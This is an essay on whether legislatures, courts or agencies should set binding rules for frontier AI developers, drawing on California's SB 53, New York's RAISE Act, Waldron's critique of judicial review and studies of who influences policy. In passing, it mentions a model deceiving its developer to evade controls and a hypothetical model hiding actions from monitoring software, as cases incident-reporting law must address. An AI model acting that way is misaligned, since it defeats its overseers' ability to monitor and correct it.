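# Who should set binding rules for frontier AI developers: legislatures, courts or agencies

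## The institutions and the decisions to be divided among them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Laws usually define these companies by the amount of computation used in training, by revenue, or by both. California's September 2025 statute, SB 53, uses both. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only large developers have the heavier duties.

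A binding rule is a requirement that a public authority can enforce by penalty, order or damages. A statute that requires a company to test its models before release is binding, whereas the company's own promise to run the same tests is a voluntary commitment that it can usually drop.

At the end of 2026, the United States is still divided over who should write binding rules for frontier AI developers. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. California and New York have passed their own laws, which Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described as de facto safety rules for the country. In December 2025, a week before New York's governor signed that state's law, President Trump issued an executive order that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), directed a Justice Department task force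 to challenge state AI laws. In November 2026, voters gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, while the presidency remains Republican. One exit poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Competing federal bills differ over both which institution should decide and what developers should have to do.

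### How each institution makes a rule

A legislature makes a rule by passing a statute, which it can do without waiting for a dispute or injury. The statute covers everyone who fits its description, including companies that do not yet exist. A legislature can also create an agency, fund it, question its officials and take away its powers.

An agency, a body of officials that works under a statute, has two main instruments. A regulation applies to a whole class of companies, as a statute does, while an order requires one named company to do something or to stop. Both depend on delegation, a grant of power in a statute. Without it, an agency can publish advice, but nobody has to follow it. Regulations also take time. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) lists the steps for a US federal agency, which prepares a regulatory analysis, obtains approval from the Office of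 Information and Regulatory Affairs (the White House office that reviews draft rules) and invites extensive public comment. Scherer warns that the product may already have caused harm or become obsolete by the time the regulation takes effect.

Courts make rules as a by-product of deciding cases, whether between a government and a company or between private parties. Suppose a person sues a developer over an injury, and a state's highest court holds that developers must take reasonable care to prevent injuries of that sort. Lower courts in that state will follow the holding, so the duty applies to every other developer doing business there, without any action by a legislator or regulator. Courts in other states may disagree, and judges who see a problem coming cannot make a rule about it until somebody sues.

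### Three judicial powers

Arguments about "the courts" and AI often run together three powers that displace elected majorities to very different degrees.

The most far-reaching power a court can have is to disable a statute. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, distinguishes strong judicial review from weak. Under strong review, a court may refuse to apply a statute that it finds contrary to individual rights, even in a case the statute plainly covers. Later courts follow that ruling, so the statute no longer has any effect even if it stays on the books. The United States has strong review. Under weak review, a court may examine a statute against a list of rights but must still apply it. In the United Kingdom, a judge can issue a "declaration of incompatibility", a formal finding that a statute conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights. The statute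 remains in force, and the declaration does not bind even the parties to the case. Its effect is political and procedural, since a minister may use it to start a fast-track amendment of the law. Waldron objects only to strong review, arguing that judges who override a statute deny citizens an equal say.

Courts reviewing agency action decide a narrower question, which is whether officials stayed within their statutory powers and followed the required procedure. Waldron leaves this practice out of his attack because almost everyone accepts that officials need legal authority for what they do. He concedes that more needs saying about agencies that act under statutes that are very old or need a great deal of interpretation. That concession matters for AI, because an agency may well have to apply words that legislators chose several model generations earlier.

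In a tort case (a lawsuit over a wrongful injury), the court decides whether one party must pay damages to another. It can do this without questioning any statute or regulation.

The three differ in what it takes to undo each decision. If legislators dislike a damages ruling, they can change the liability rule by ordinary statute. They can also pass an ordinary statute to give an agency the power it needs if a court annuls a regulation because the agency lacked that power. But if the US Supreme Court holds that a statute violates the Constitution, the statute's supporters need a constitutional amendment or for the Court to overrule itself. Someone can therefore consistently want judges to scrutinize agencies closely and award large damages, but not to have the power to overturn statutes.

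### Six decisions inside one rule

"Who should regulate AI?" is too coarse a question to answer, because any rule involves at least six decisions and they need not all go to the same body:

1. **The general duties.** What must frontier developers do, and how much risk is acceptable?
2. **The details.** Which thresholds, deadlines, tests and forms turn the duty into something a company can follow?
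3. **The application to one company.** Did this developer break the rule, and what happens to it if so?
4. **Compensation for harm.** Who pays the people who get hurt?
5. **The last word.** Who prevails when someone claims that the rule violates rights or exceeds its maker's powers?
6. **The level of government.** Does a city, a state or the nation make each of these choices?

A duty to report serious incidents looks like about the simplest rule one could impose on a developer, and it raises all six.

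California's legislature set the general duty itself. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and defines four kinds. The first three are tampering with or theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" here means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These definitions involve value judgements. For example, a theft of weights that injures nobody falls outside the first category, although many people would want their government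 to hear about it.

California and New York both set even a detail such as the deadline for reporting safety incidents by statute. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York allows 72 hours, and Fisher Phillips, a law firm, says this shorter limit was among the most contentious points in the negotiations over the state's law. New York relies more on officials for other details. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

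A developer might discover that one of its models has been hiding actions from the company's monitoring software, conclude that this did not "materially" increase catastrophic risk, and file no report. Someone then has to decide whether the company was right. In New York, the new office and the state's attorney general share enforcement, according to Davis Polk. Axios reports that the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The stakes are much higher when the remedy is an order to halt a model. One federal bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue such an order directly. A rival draft from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge for it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

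If the hidden fault recurs and injures someone, the company pays the penalty to the state, so the victim has to sue for compensation. A legislature or a court must then decide whether the victim can sue at all, and whether the missing report counts as evidence of carelessness. Some bills before Congress would create new rights to sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

The company might challenge the requirement in two ways. It could argue that a state may not compel it to speak about its own products, which would ask a court to strike down the statute. Or it could argue that the reporting form written by New York's office demands more than the statute allows, in which case a court could strike down only the form. A British court that accepted the first argument against an Act of Parliament could declare that the Act conflicts with the company's rights, but could not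 strike it down.

Another question is which level of government should set the rules. According to LegiPlex's summary, SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier developers, so a Californian city cannot add its own. The statute also lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the Californian one, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Whether Congress should go further and bar state reporting duties is disputed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety.

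These decisions overlap. When a legislature writes a vague standard such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" into a statute, it formally sets the general duty, but it also delegates much of that decision, intentionally or not, to whoever first applies the words to a difficult case.

### An early attempt at an allocation

Scherer, a practising lawyer, wrote his 2016 article when a few states had rules on self-driving cars and drones but almost no other rules addressed AI. He knew of no earlier work on which type of government institution was best equipped to regulate it. He proposed that legislatures set the principles, agencies work out the substance, and courts allocate responsibility after harm occurs.

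The case for legislatures rests on legitimacy. Elected members have the best claim to decide questions of value, such as how much public risk to accept and whether machines should ever take over certain military or police functions. But Scherer saw weaknesses in legislatures. Voters choose candidates on their whole platform and seldom know what is in a bill, and one party committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls. Legislators also lack technical knowledge and get much of what they do know from lobbyists and brief hearings. Scherer argued that they can compensate by delegating and then supervising.

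Agencies can hire specialists, investigate on their own initiative and act before anyone is hurt. Scherer thought that expertise and the power to act early might both be less useful with a new technology than with an established one. The few people who understand the newest systems can earn more at the companies that build them, and experts on current systems may misjudge later ones. An agency's design is also flexible mostly before the agency is created, because the founding statute fixes its leadership and procedures. Independence shields officials from electoral pressure but also cuts them off from the public.

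Courts are good at establishing what happened in one case but poor at judging what usually happens. Evidence at trial centres on the feature that caused the injury, so a jury may never hear about a technology's benefits or its other dangers. Lawyers pick cases that will pay, and these may not be the ones that would prevent the most harm. Yet courts were once the main way of handling risk. Scherer said in a later talk that before industrialisation there were no specialised agencies, and the law dealt with risks by resolving individual disputes.

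He used the comparison to propose a statute. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would be liable even if they had been careful, and the victim could recover full damages from any one of them. Courts would decide whether the system that caused the harm was still the version the agency had certified. The legislature would decide only one detail, whether to ratify the agency's definition of AI, because that definition determines how far the agency's power reaches.

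Scherer had stressed that AI systems do things their designers cannot foresee. If so, it is hard to see how an agency's staff could certify one as safe, an objection raised in an early commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The objection is strong, especially for the severe risks that frontier laws address. Scherer allowed that a truly catastrophic risk might call for something closer to drug approval, where no product reaches the market without permission.

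Scherer's view of state governments has also held up poorly over the past ten years. He set them aside because AI research moves easily, so a single state could regulate only a small fraction of it. California and New York have legislated anyway. Part of the explanation is his own prediction that the most advanced work would gather in large, highly visible corporations, which are easier for a state to find and fine than scattered programmers. The rest of his comparison holds up as a list of strengths and weaknesses. It is less useful as a guide to how institutions behave under pressure, because he noted that money buys influence in all three but declined to say where it buys most.

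### What happens when no institution acts

If legislatures, agencies and courts all hold back, developers make most of these decisions themselves. Before California's SB 53, the major companies had written their own safety frameworks, which are plans for finding and limiting severe risks from their models. The legislature noted this in the statute's findings and complained that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. Each company chose what to measure, which level of danger was too high and when to tell the public.

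The remaining rules come from general law written for other purposes. A 2026 analysis in the National Law Review describes federal officials applying consumer-protection law to companies' claims about their AI products, including safety claims, and civil-rights law to the outcomes of automated decisions. Government purchasing contracts turn federal policy into enforceable terms for suppliers, and buyers come to treat formally voluntary technical standards as a minimum. Ordinary tort law remains available to anyone who can prove an injury and its cause. So a developer that no statute requires to publish a safety plan may still be held liable for a false statement in a plan it chose to publish, though not for failing to write one.

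## Testing the argument that legislatures give citizens equal influence

The usual argument for giving legislatures the last word is that voters choose legislators but not judges. This argument is incomplete, because American voters do not choose the Secretary of Defense either and, as Dworkin observed in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), people do not consider that seriously undemocratic.

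Waldron has a more careful version. It rests on equal influence, the ideal that each citizen has as much say over common decisions as any other, and he offers it only for societies that meet four assumptions:

1. Democratic institutions work reasonably well. All adults can vote, elections are fair and regular, and the legislature debates bills at length. Some of the laws it passes may still be unjust.
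2. Courts work reasonably well too. Judges are independent and mostly unelected. They wait for someone to bring a case, hear two opposing sides and build on earlier decisions.
3. Most citizens and officials care about individual and minority rights.
4. They nevertheless disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what those rights are and what they require.

He considers these assumptions realistic for modern democracies, but he leaves open whether legislatures in the United States have become so defective that the argument doesn't apply there. This matters here because many of the laws in dispute are American.

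The fourth assumption explains why a society needs a procedure. Suppose a legislature requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Two citizens both value free speech, but one believes that a government violates it by forcing a company to publish its own view of its risks, while the other believes that freedom of speech never covered a manufacturer's safety plans. Telling them that the statute stands unless it violates a right would be useless, because they disagree about whether it does. They need a way of deciding that both could accept as fair before either knows who will win.

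Reasons for preferring one procedure to another can be outcome-related, concerning which is more likely to reach the right answer, or process-related, concerning who is entitled to take part, whatever the answer. Waldron illustrates process-related reasons with a parent and child on a bus. Another passenger might judge better whether the child deserves punishment, but the decision still belongs to the parent. He argues that the outcome-related reasons for and against judicial review are inconclusive and that the process-related reasons almost all favor the legislature.

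The philosopher Thomas Christiano objected early on that people disagree about fair procedures as much as they disagree about rights. If we need a procedure to settle disagreements about rights, we seem to need another to settle disagreements about that procedure, and so on without end. Waldron replies that a society has to design some procedure anyway, and that it must ask whether the design is fair even though people will answer differently. This reply seems sufficient, but it makes his own answer one more contestable view about fairness, which he has to defend on its merits.

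### Two questions from a citizen who lost

Waldron imagines a citizen who disagrees with a decision about rights and asks why she should put up with it. Nobody can persuade her that the decision was correct, so she turns to how it was made and asks why these people got to decide and why the deciders who agreed with her did not get more weight.

Her first question, when she asks it about a legislature, is why some five hundred people should settle a matter for a quarter of a billion. The answer is that she and every other citizen had an equal part in choosing them. The answer to her second question is majority decision: the option with more than half the votes wins, and each vote counts the same. Giving her allies extra weight would have meant giving somebody else's allies less. Citizens use a version of majority decision to choose representatives, and representatives use it to choose laws,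 so the whole process roughly resembles a vote among all the citizens.

Electing representatives who then vote on laws gives citizens only roughly equal influence, and the inequality can be large. With two parties and 435 districts that each have the same number of voters, a party that wins 218 districts by a single vote each, and gets no votes in the others, controls the chamber with about a quarter of the national vote. Real results are far less extreme, but the two-stage design allows this one. Waldron asks only for reasonable fairness and a legislature that can correct serious distortions when citizens point them out.

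If the US Supreme Court made the decision, her first question is harder to answer. An elected president nominated the nine justices and elected senators confirmed them, so they have some connection to the voters. But legitimacy is partly comparative, and legislators must regularly face the voters while justices need not. Waldron adds that even where voters elect judges, as in some American states, judges do not approach their work as representatives of the voters.

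Her second question raises a less familiar problem, because courts also decide by majority. Five justices defeat four, however good the minority's arguments are. Legislators can demand equal votes because they stand for citizens who are entitled to equal treatment. Justices represent nobody and sit on the court to perform a function, so fairness to them does not require that their votes count equally. Waldron says he knows of no elementary defence of majority voting among judges and has never heard a supporter of judicial review raise the subject.

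Supporters of judicial review also answer that judges merely enforce a bill of rights that the people adopted. Another answer is that the people bound themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Waldron replies to both that the people never committed themselves on the point now in dispute, because a phrase like "freedom of speech" does not settle whether a developer may keep its safety plan secret. It does not help that the people can amend the constitution if they dislike a ruling, because amendments usually need more than a majority, and the dissenting citizen can ask why the judges' view should have that advantage.

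### What is special about majority decision

Waldron takes the fairness of majority decision as established and cites a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. It applies to a choice between two options, x and y. Each voter supports x (write this as +1), supports y (−1) or abstains (0). A decision rule turns every possible list of votes into a win for x, a win for y or a tie. May asked which rules satisfy four conditions:

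- Decisiveness: every possible list of votes leads to exactly one of the three results.
- Anonymity: if two voters swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied, and one voter moves towards x while nobody moves away, x wins outright.

Only simple majority decision satisfies all four. Under this rule, x wins if the sum of the votes is above zero, y wins if it is below zero, and they tie if it is zero.

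The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the vote totals matter. If the totals are equal, reversing every vote leaves them unchanged, so the result cannot change. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie, the only result that is its own reverse. By positive responsiveness, one more voter moving towards x breaks the tie in favour of x, and additional supporters keep x ahead. The same reasoning applies to y.

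Strong judicial review violates two of these conditions. It violates anonymity because the law might change if a justice and a shopkeeper swapped opinions about compelled speech. It violates neutrality because a court can block a statute but cannot pass one, which favors the status quo.

A strict reading of May's conditions would also condemn other features of lawmaking. A senator's opinion matters more than a shopkeeper's. A second chamber and a presidential veto both favour leaving the law as it is, yet Waldron approves of second chambers. The theorem therefore supports majority decision within one body whose members have equal claims. Whether a whole constitution treats citizens as equals is a looser judgement, and Waldron treats it as one when he speaks of a reasonable approximation.

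The theorem also covers only two options, whereas legislators who write an AI statute usually have several. Suppose that one third of a chamber prefers no rule, then a reporting duty, then licensing. A second third prefers reporting, then licensing, then no rule. The last third prefers licensing, then no rule, then reporting, because its members think that reports give false reassurance. In votes between two options, reporting beats licensing, licensing beats no rule, and no rule beats reporting, each by two to one. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the law, and so has more influence than any other member even though all the votes count equally.

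### Whether a majority is likely to be right

Majority decisions might also deserve respect because majorities tend to reach the correct answer. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. His jury theorem assumes a question with one correct and one incorrect answer. Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n.

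Three voters who are each right 55% of the time are all right with probability 0.55³, or about 0.166. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.408. Together that makes about 57%, slightly better than one voter alone. The improvement continues as the group grows:

| Independent voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
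|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 9 (the US Supreme Court) | 62% | 38% |
| 435 (the US House of Representatives) | 98% | 2% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority in a large group of independent voters is almost certainly right if each voter does slightly better than a coin toss, and almost certainly wrong if each does slightly worse. Waldron mentions the theorem mainly to keep his opponents from relying on it. If they use it to justify majority voting among nine judges, he can reply that a legislature has many more voters. Nine judges would each have to be right about 80% of the time to match 435 independent legislators who are each right 55% of the time.

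But legislators seldom vote independently. If all 435 follow their party leaders, and the larger party's leaders are right 55% of the time, the chamber is also right 55% of the time, because the majority's votes all repeat its leaders' judgement. A majority of nine independent judges of the same ability would be right 62% of the time. In a less extreme case, two disciplined parties of 200 members each vote on opposite sides and cancel out, leaving 35 independent members of the same ability to decide. The chamber is then right about 72% of the time.

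Party discipline does less damage if members think for themselves before they unite. If the larger party has 219 members who vote freely in a private meeting and then all support the result in the chamber, the outcome is right about 93% of the time. Courts have the same weakness, since five justices who always vote together also amount to one judgement. Of all legislative debates, Waldron most admires the House of Commons' 1966 debate on abortion, which took place after the parties had suspended their usual discipline.

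Some disputes about AI also probably lack the kind of answer that a majority is good at finding. Dworkin separates questions that depend on what people want from those that do not. If a town should build whichever of a baseball stadium or an ice rink would get more use, a vote is a good way to choose, but a vote is no evidence about whether capital punishment is wrong. How much risk the public will accept in return for better medicines is partly a question about what people want, but whether a duty to publish violates a developer's freedom of speech is not. On technical questions, such as whether a computing threshold catches the dangerous models, nobody has shown that the average legislator does better than chance, especially when the same few lobbyists have briefed them all. Condorcet's theorem therefore gives no general reason to prefer either institution, and Waldron's argument has to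 rest on fairness.

### Whether legitimacy has other sources

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, accepts for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights. He objects that Waldron treats democratic legitimacy as the only kind. Citizens may also have reason to respect a decision they dislike if it came from a system designed to make rights violations unlikely. Fallon separately argues that judicial review can prevent violations, because failing to protect a right is often a worse mistake than protecting it too much. If he is right, review could make a government more legitimate overall while making it somewhat less democratic.

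He offers two examples of unequal power that most people consider fair. One juror out of twelve can block a criminal conviction, and the Federal Reserve Board sets interest rates without asking the voters. These examples show that unequal power can be fair, but neither is much like strong judicial review, because in both, elected majorities keep control of the general rule. A jury that acquits a defendant leaves the criminal statute in force for the next defendant, and Congress can change the Federal Reserve's powers by ordinary legislation.

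Fallon's argument is stronger for judicial review that a legislature can override. Waldron suggests in passing that even this form is unfair, because a court's ruling about rights makes it politically harder to disagree. Fallon replies that the same objection would apply to an independent commission that draws electoral districts, even if legislators could reject its maps. Every constitution puts obstacles in the way of the current majority, and Waldron himself likes some of them, such as second chambers. If a majority wants a court to check its work and can dismiss the court's conclusions by an ordinary vote, it is hard to see who has lost an equal say. *In Defense of Judicial Review*, another reply to Waldron, gives an outcome-based reason for review, which is that it insulates disputed rights from immediate public pressure. The paper also accepts that a weaker form of review would be consistent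 with this reason.

Fallon's case for strong judicial review depends on the premise that courts reduce violations of fundamental rights, which he assumes and does not try to prove. Waldron agrees that it would count very heavily in an institution's favour if it were clearly better at determining people's rights. On this point they disagree more about the facts than about the philosophy.

Defending judges by their results also makes it harder to reject unequal voting. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated citizens extra votes because he thought they would choose better. The philosopher Richard Arneson argued in 1993 that anyone who accepts judicial supremacy for the sake of better outcomes has no principled objection to Mill's scheme, and called judicial supremacy "plural votes by other means". Borgebund and Matravers (2024), in *Judicial review, plural weighted voting, and democracy*,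 examined the obvious ways of distinguishing the two and found none fully satisfactory. They noted, for instance, that extra votes change how a society counts opinions, while judicial review limits what the count can decide. But in both cases a few people get more power than the rest because they are supposed to use it well. Most people would reject a proposal to give machine-learning researchers two votes each on AI safety, although the researchers probably know more than the average voter. Someone who defends a judicial veto on the ground of expertise has to explain why expertise does not also justify the extra votes.

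### Equal votes, equal influence and equal status

Dworkin criticizes the ideal of equality on which Waldron relies. He distinguishes impact, the difference a person can make by her own vote alone, from influence, which also includes the difference she makes by persuading others. He argues that equal impact among private citizens is not enough, since even the subjects of a dictatorship have equal impact, because they have none, and a censor can silence someone without affecting her vote. He also thinks it unreasonable to demand equal impact between citizens and officials, because no representative government could provide it.

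Equal influence is unattractive for a different reason. If wealth were fairly distributed, Dworkin would see nothing wrong with some citizens swaying more people than others because they had studied harder or earned more trust. He thinks people who object to a billionaire's political influence are really objecting to the unjust distribution of wealth behind it. On his view, a computer scientist whose testimony changes many minds has wronged nobody, even if she has a thousand times her neighbour's influence.

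This does little to weaken Waldron's argument, which requires that citizens have an equal vote and an equal chance to speak, not that they be equally persuasive. Justices prevail because their votes have an effect that other people's votes lack, not because they persuade anyone outside the court. The dissenting citizen was complaining about this inequality.

Dworkin's positive view is a more serious challenge. He argued in *Freedom's Law*, a later book that Waldron discusses at length, that a majority has no authority over anyone it does not treat with equal concern and respect. If terrorists decide a hostage's fate by majority vote, giving the hostage a vote does not make the decision legitimate. On this view, people must have equal status before equal votes can give a majority authority over them. A court that correctly strikes down a statute incompatible with equal status therefore makes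 the country more democratic, whoever appointed the judges.

Waldron has two answers. First, it matters who settles a dispute even when the dispute is about the conditions of democracy. A procedure that excluded women would be unfair even if it were being used to decide how to make voting fair. Second, no society has ever shown equal respect if that requires citizens to hold the correct view of one another's rights. But if it requires them to take those rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are, a society that meets his third assumption does show it, even when the majority gets something wrong. The second answer is convincing for such a society, but it does not apply to one in which the majority despises some group, and Waldron does not claim that it does.

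In *Rule Over None II* (2014), Niko Kolodny argues that democracy is part of what it means for people to live as social equals, with nobody superior or inferior to anyone else. This gives a reason to care about an equal say without treating influence as a good to share out evenly. He holds that if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say, meaning an equal opportunity to influence the decision. A citizen who stays at home or argues badly has still had that opportunity. A coin toss also meets the requirement because it gives nobody a say, so the requirement alone cannot establish that people should govern themselves. In *Authority, Equality and Democracy* (2005), Marmor uses fairness to argue for a related principle, that a legitimate political authority needs an equal distribution of political power.

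Kolodny's standard supports Waldron's comparison, because no ordinary citizen has anything like a justice's opportunity to settle a constitutional case. But it also counts against legislatures, because a senator has far more opportunity for influence than the people she represents. The strongest defence of that inequality is that they may remove her. If opportunity includes the means of reaching voters and lawmakers, a company that can pay for lobbyists and advertisements threatens equality even when every vote counts the same.

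### Courts that protect the democratic process

The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely proposed a narrower role for judges in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that some limits on majorities are part of what makes majority rule work. Voters cannot make an informed choice if officials censor the news, so a court that stops the censorship protects democracy even when most people want the censorship. Ely applied similar reasoning to segregated schools, because systematic discrimination deprives a group of political influence that others have. But as Dworkin summarises him, people who lose a fair political contest because too few voters agree with them have no complaint about democracy. Dworkin objects that this leaves many familiar rights without a democratic defence, including religious freedom and the ban on cruel punishments.

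Waldron partly agrees with Ely. He accepts that his own argument fails for what American lawyers call discrete and insular minorities, groups that face prejudice and share too few interests with others to build coalitions. But he says courts help these groups only if judges are less prejudiced than legislators.

Frontier developers are not such a minority. They have customers, investors and suppliers whose interests overlap with theirs, and officials in several governments are eager to hear from them. If a developer fails to stop a testing requirement, it has lost a political argument, and Ely's theory gives a court no reason to strike the requirement down. A court would have a reason to intervene if a statute made models refuse to criticise the government, or punished a developer for publishing research that embarrassed a regulator, because such rules would interfere with the debate through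 which voters judge their representatives. Ely's theory therefore favours close judicial scrutiny of AI laws that control political speech, but gives little support to scrutiny of laws on testing, security or incident reports.

### The right to contest a law

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont defends judicial review as something that citizens do. According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, which discusses her book, she values the right to reopen public debate about a law and focus it on whether the law is constitutional, which ordinary politics cannot guarantee. An outvoted citizen can still require the others to explain how their law treats her as free and equal. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, a reply to her critics, Lafont makes this part of a wider account in which political deliberation matters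 because it lets citizens take part in governing themselves.

Waldron anticipated this kind of argument. He agrees that litigation lets citizens take part in politics, but he argues that it is not bound by the principle of political equality, and that people tend to turn to courts when they want more influence than an election would give them. He also accepts that legislators may overlook a right that their statute threatens, and that citizens need some way to point this out. Weak review gives them one. This seems the right response to Lafont, because her argument is about forcing a majority to give reasons, and a court can do that without the power to overrule the majority.

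A frontier developer is likely to be the one challenging a safety statute in court, and it has probably already put its objections to the committee that wrote the bill. If Lafont's right exists to help people whom politics has ignored, the developer needs it less than almost anyone.

In *Judicial Democracy*, Hughes argues that a government is democratic to the extent that it offers egalitarian forms of participation, and that influencing the law through the courts can be one of them. His argument extends beyond constitutional cases and is most plausible for ordinary lawsuits for damages. Someone injured by a faulty model can make its developer answer her in court without first persuading a majority of voters. But whether her participation is equal to the company's depends a good deal on whether she can afford a lawyer.

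### When the rule binds a private developer

All of this concerns strong review, the power of courts to disable a statute. The dissenting citizen gets better answers to her two questions when she asks them about the other things courts do.

A judge should decide whether a developer broke a reporting statute, because somebody has to apply the legislature's words to the facts and a vote would be a poor way to do it. Waldron accepts, on a point he credits to Dworkin, that majority decision suits choices between general rules but not choices about particular people. For example, passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat may fairly vote on whether to draw lots, but not on which of them to throw into the sea. By the same reasoning, a legislature can decide what every large developer must report, but it should not vote on whether a named developer is guilty.

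When a court stops an agency from exceeding its powers, it upholds the elected legislature's choice. The hard cases are still those involving old or vague statutes, where the judge may be making the choice herself. Waldron says that one could see extending his argument to these cases either as an attractive application or as a sign that something has gone wrong with the argument. Damages suits raise a milder worry. Judges who create a duty of care make law without having won an election, but the citizens' representatives can undo the duty with an ordinary statute.

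Waldron's doubts apply to only some disputes between state and national law. A judge who sets aside a state's AI statute because Congress has displaced it is enforcing one legislature's decision against another's. The doubts return if she relies instead on her own theory of how the Constitution divides power between the states and the nation. Waldron points out that the text does not settle how the two levels should now relate, so the justices settle it by voting among themselves.

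When the law constrains an AI developer, the company has no vote and no claim to one. Its owners and employees are citizens who already have an equal say, and giving the company a further say would in effect count some of them twice. The company can still bring claims about rights, such as a claim that a duty to publish compels speech, but on Waldron's assumptions a legislature should settle exactly those disagreements. He notes that American courts struck down some 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935, when they enforced freedom of contract against laws on working conditions. A constitutional right of companies to keep their safety plans secret could restrict AI legislation in a similar way.

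If no binding rule exists, a developer's directors decide how much danger the public will face from its next model. The dissenting citizen can ask why they should decide, and why the voting procedure that elects them is fair. Citizens did not elect the directors, and no elected official confirmed them. Shareholders typically vote in proportion to the shares they own, which clearly violates anonymity. This extends Waldron's argument, since he compares only public institutions. The extension would not entitle a town to vote on a bakery's bread, because it works only where a private decision puts serious risks on people who never agreed to them, as the release of a dangerous model could.

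Equal influence is a strong reason for elected legislators, rather than the developers themselves, to set the general duties. It is a much weaker guide to how detailed a statute should be or how much an agency may decide under it. People in other countries who would share the danger cannot vote for the legislature, and a national court would not give them a say either.

The argument depends on its first assumption. If developers can buy a larger say in the legislature than their owners' and employees' votes would give them, the answer to "Why them?" is weaker. Waldron would then ask whether citizens could fix the legislature, whether courts would do better, and whether relying on judges would make the legislature harder to fix. He would not conclude from this that judges should take over.

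## Checking who influences legislatures, agencies and courts in practice

Waldron's argument works only where the legislature is in reasonably good order, and he left open whether American legislatures still are. Checking this requires finding out who influences them, which is harder than finding out who gets the laws they want, because those people may have brought the laws about or may just have agreed with whoever did.

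### How far policy follows the rich

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known attempt to tell these apart in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens's team had collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. The main analysis used 1,779 of them. For each one, Gilens and Page estimated support for the change among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income. They also scored the positions of major interest groups and recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

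The preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predict policy when considered alone. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the estimated effect of average citizens' preferences fell to near zero (0.03), compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. A proposed change had about an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent Americans supported it, and about a 45% chance when four in five did. Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not drawn that conclusion.

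The study's "affluent" Americans are those at the 90th percentile of household income, which was about $146,000 in 2012, so it measures the influence of well-paid professionals better than that of people who found AI companies. Its data also end eight years before *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that opened the way for super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate.

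The main statistical objection is that rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. The correlation between their levels of support was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for shared survey errors. The model's estimates of each group's separate influence therefore depend on the few questions on which the groups diverge. Bashir (2015) tested the same kind of regression on artificial data in which middle-income preferences had a real effect, a little over half as large as that of the affluent. In more than 20% of trials, the regression estimated the middle-income effect as essentially zero. He also pointed out that the original model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and that nine questions about a single trade agreement, NAFTA, count as nine separate victories for the wealthy.

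*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) counted how often each income group got its way on policy questions. Majorities of the rich and the middle class took the same side on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich won 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, as Bashir also found. The poor did much worse, with proposals that only they supported passing less than a fifth of the time.

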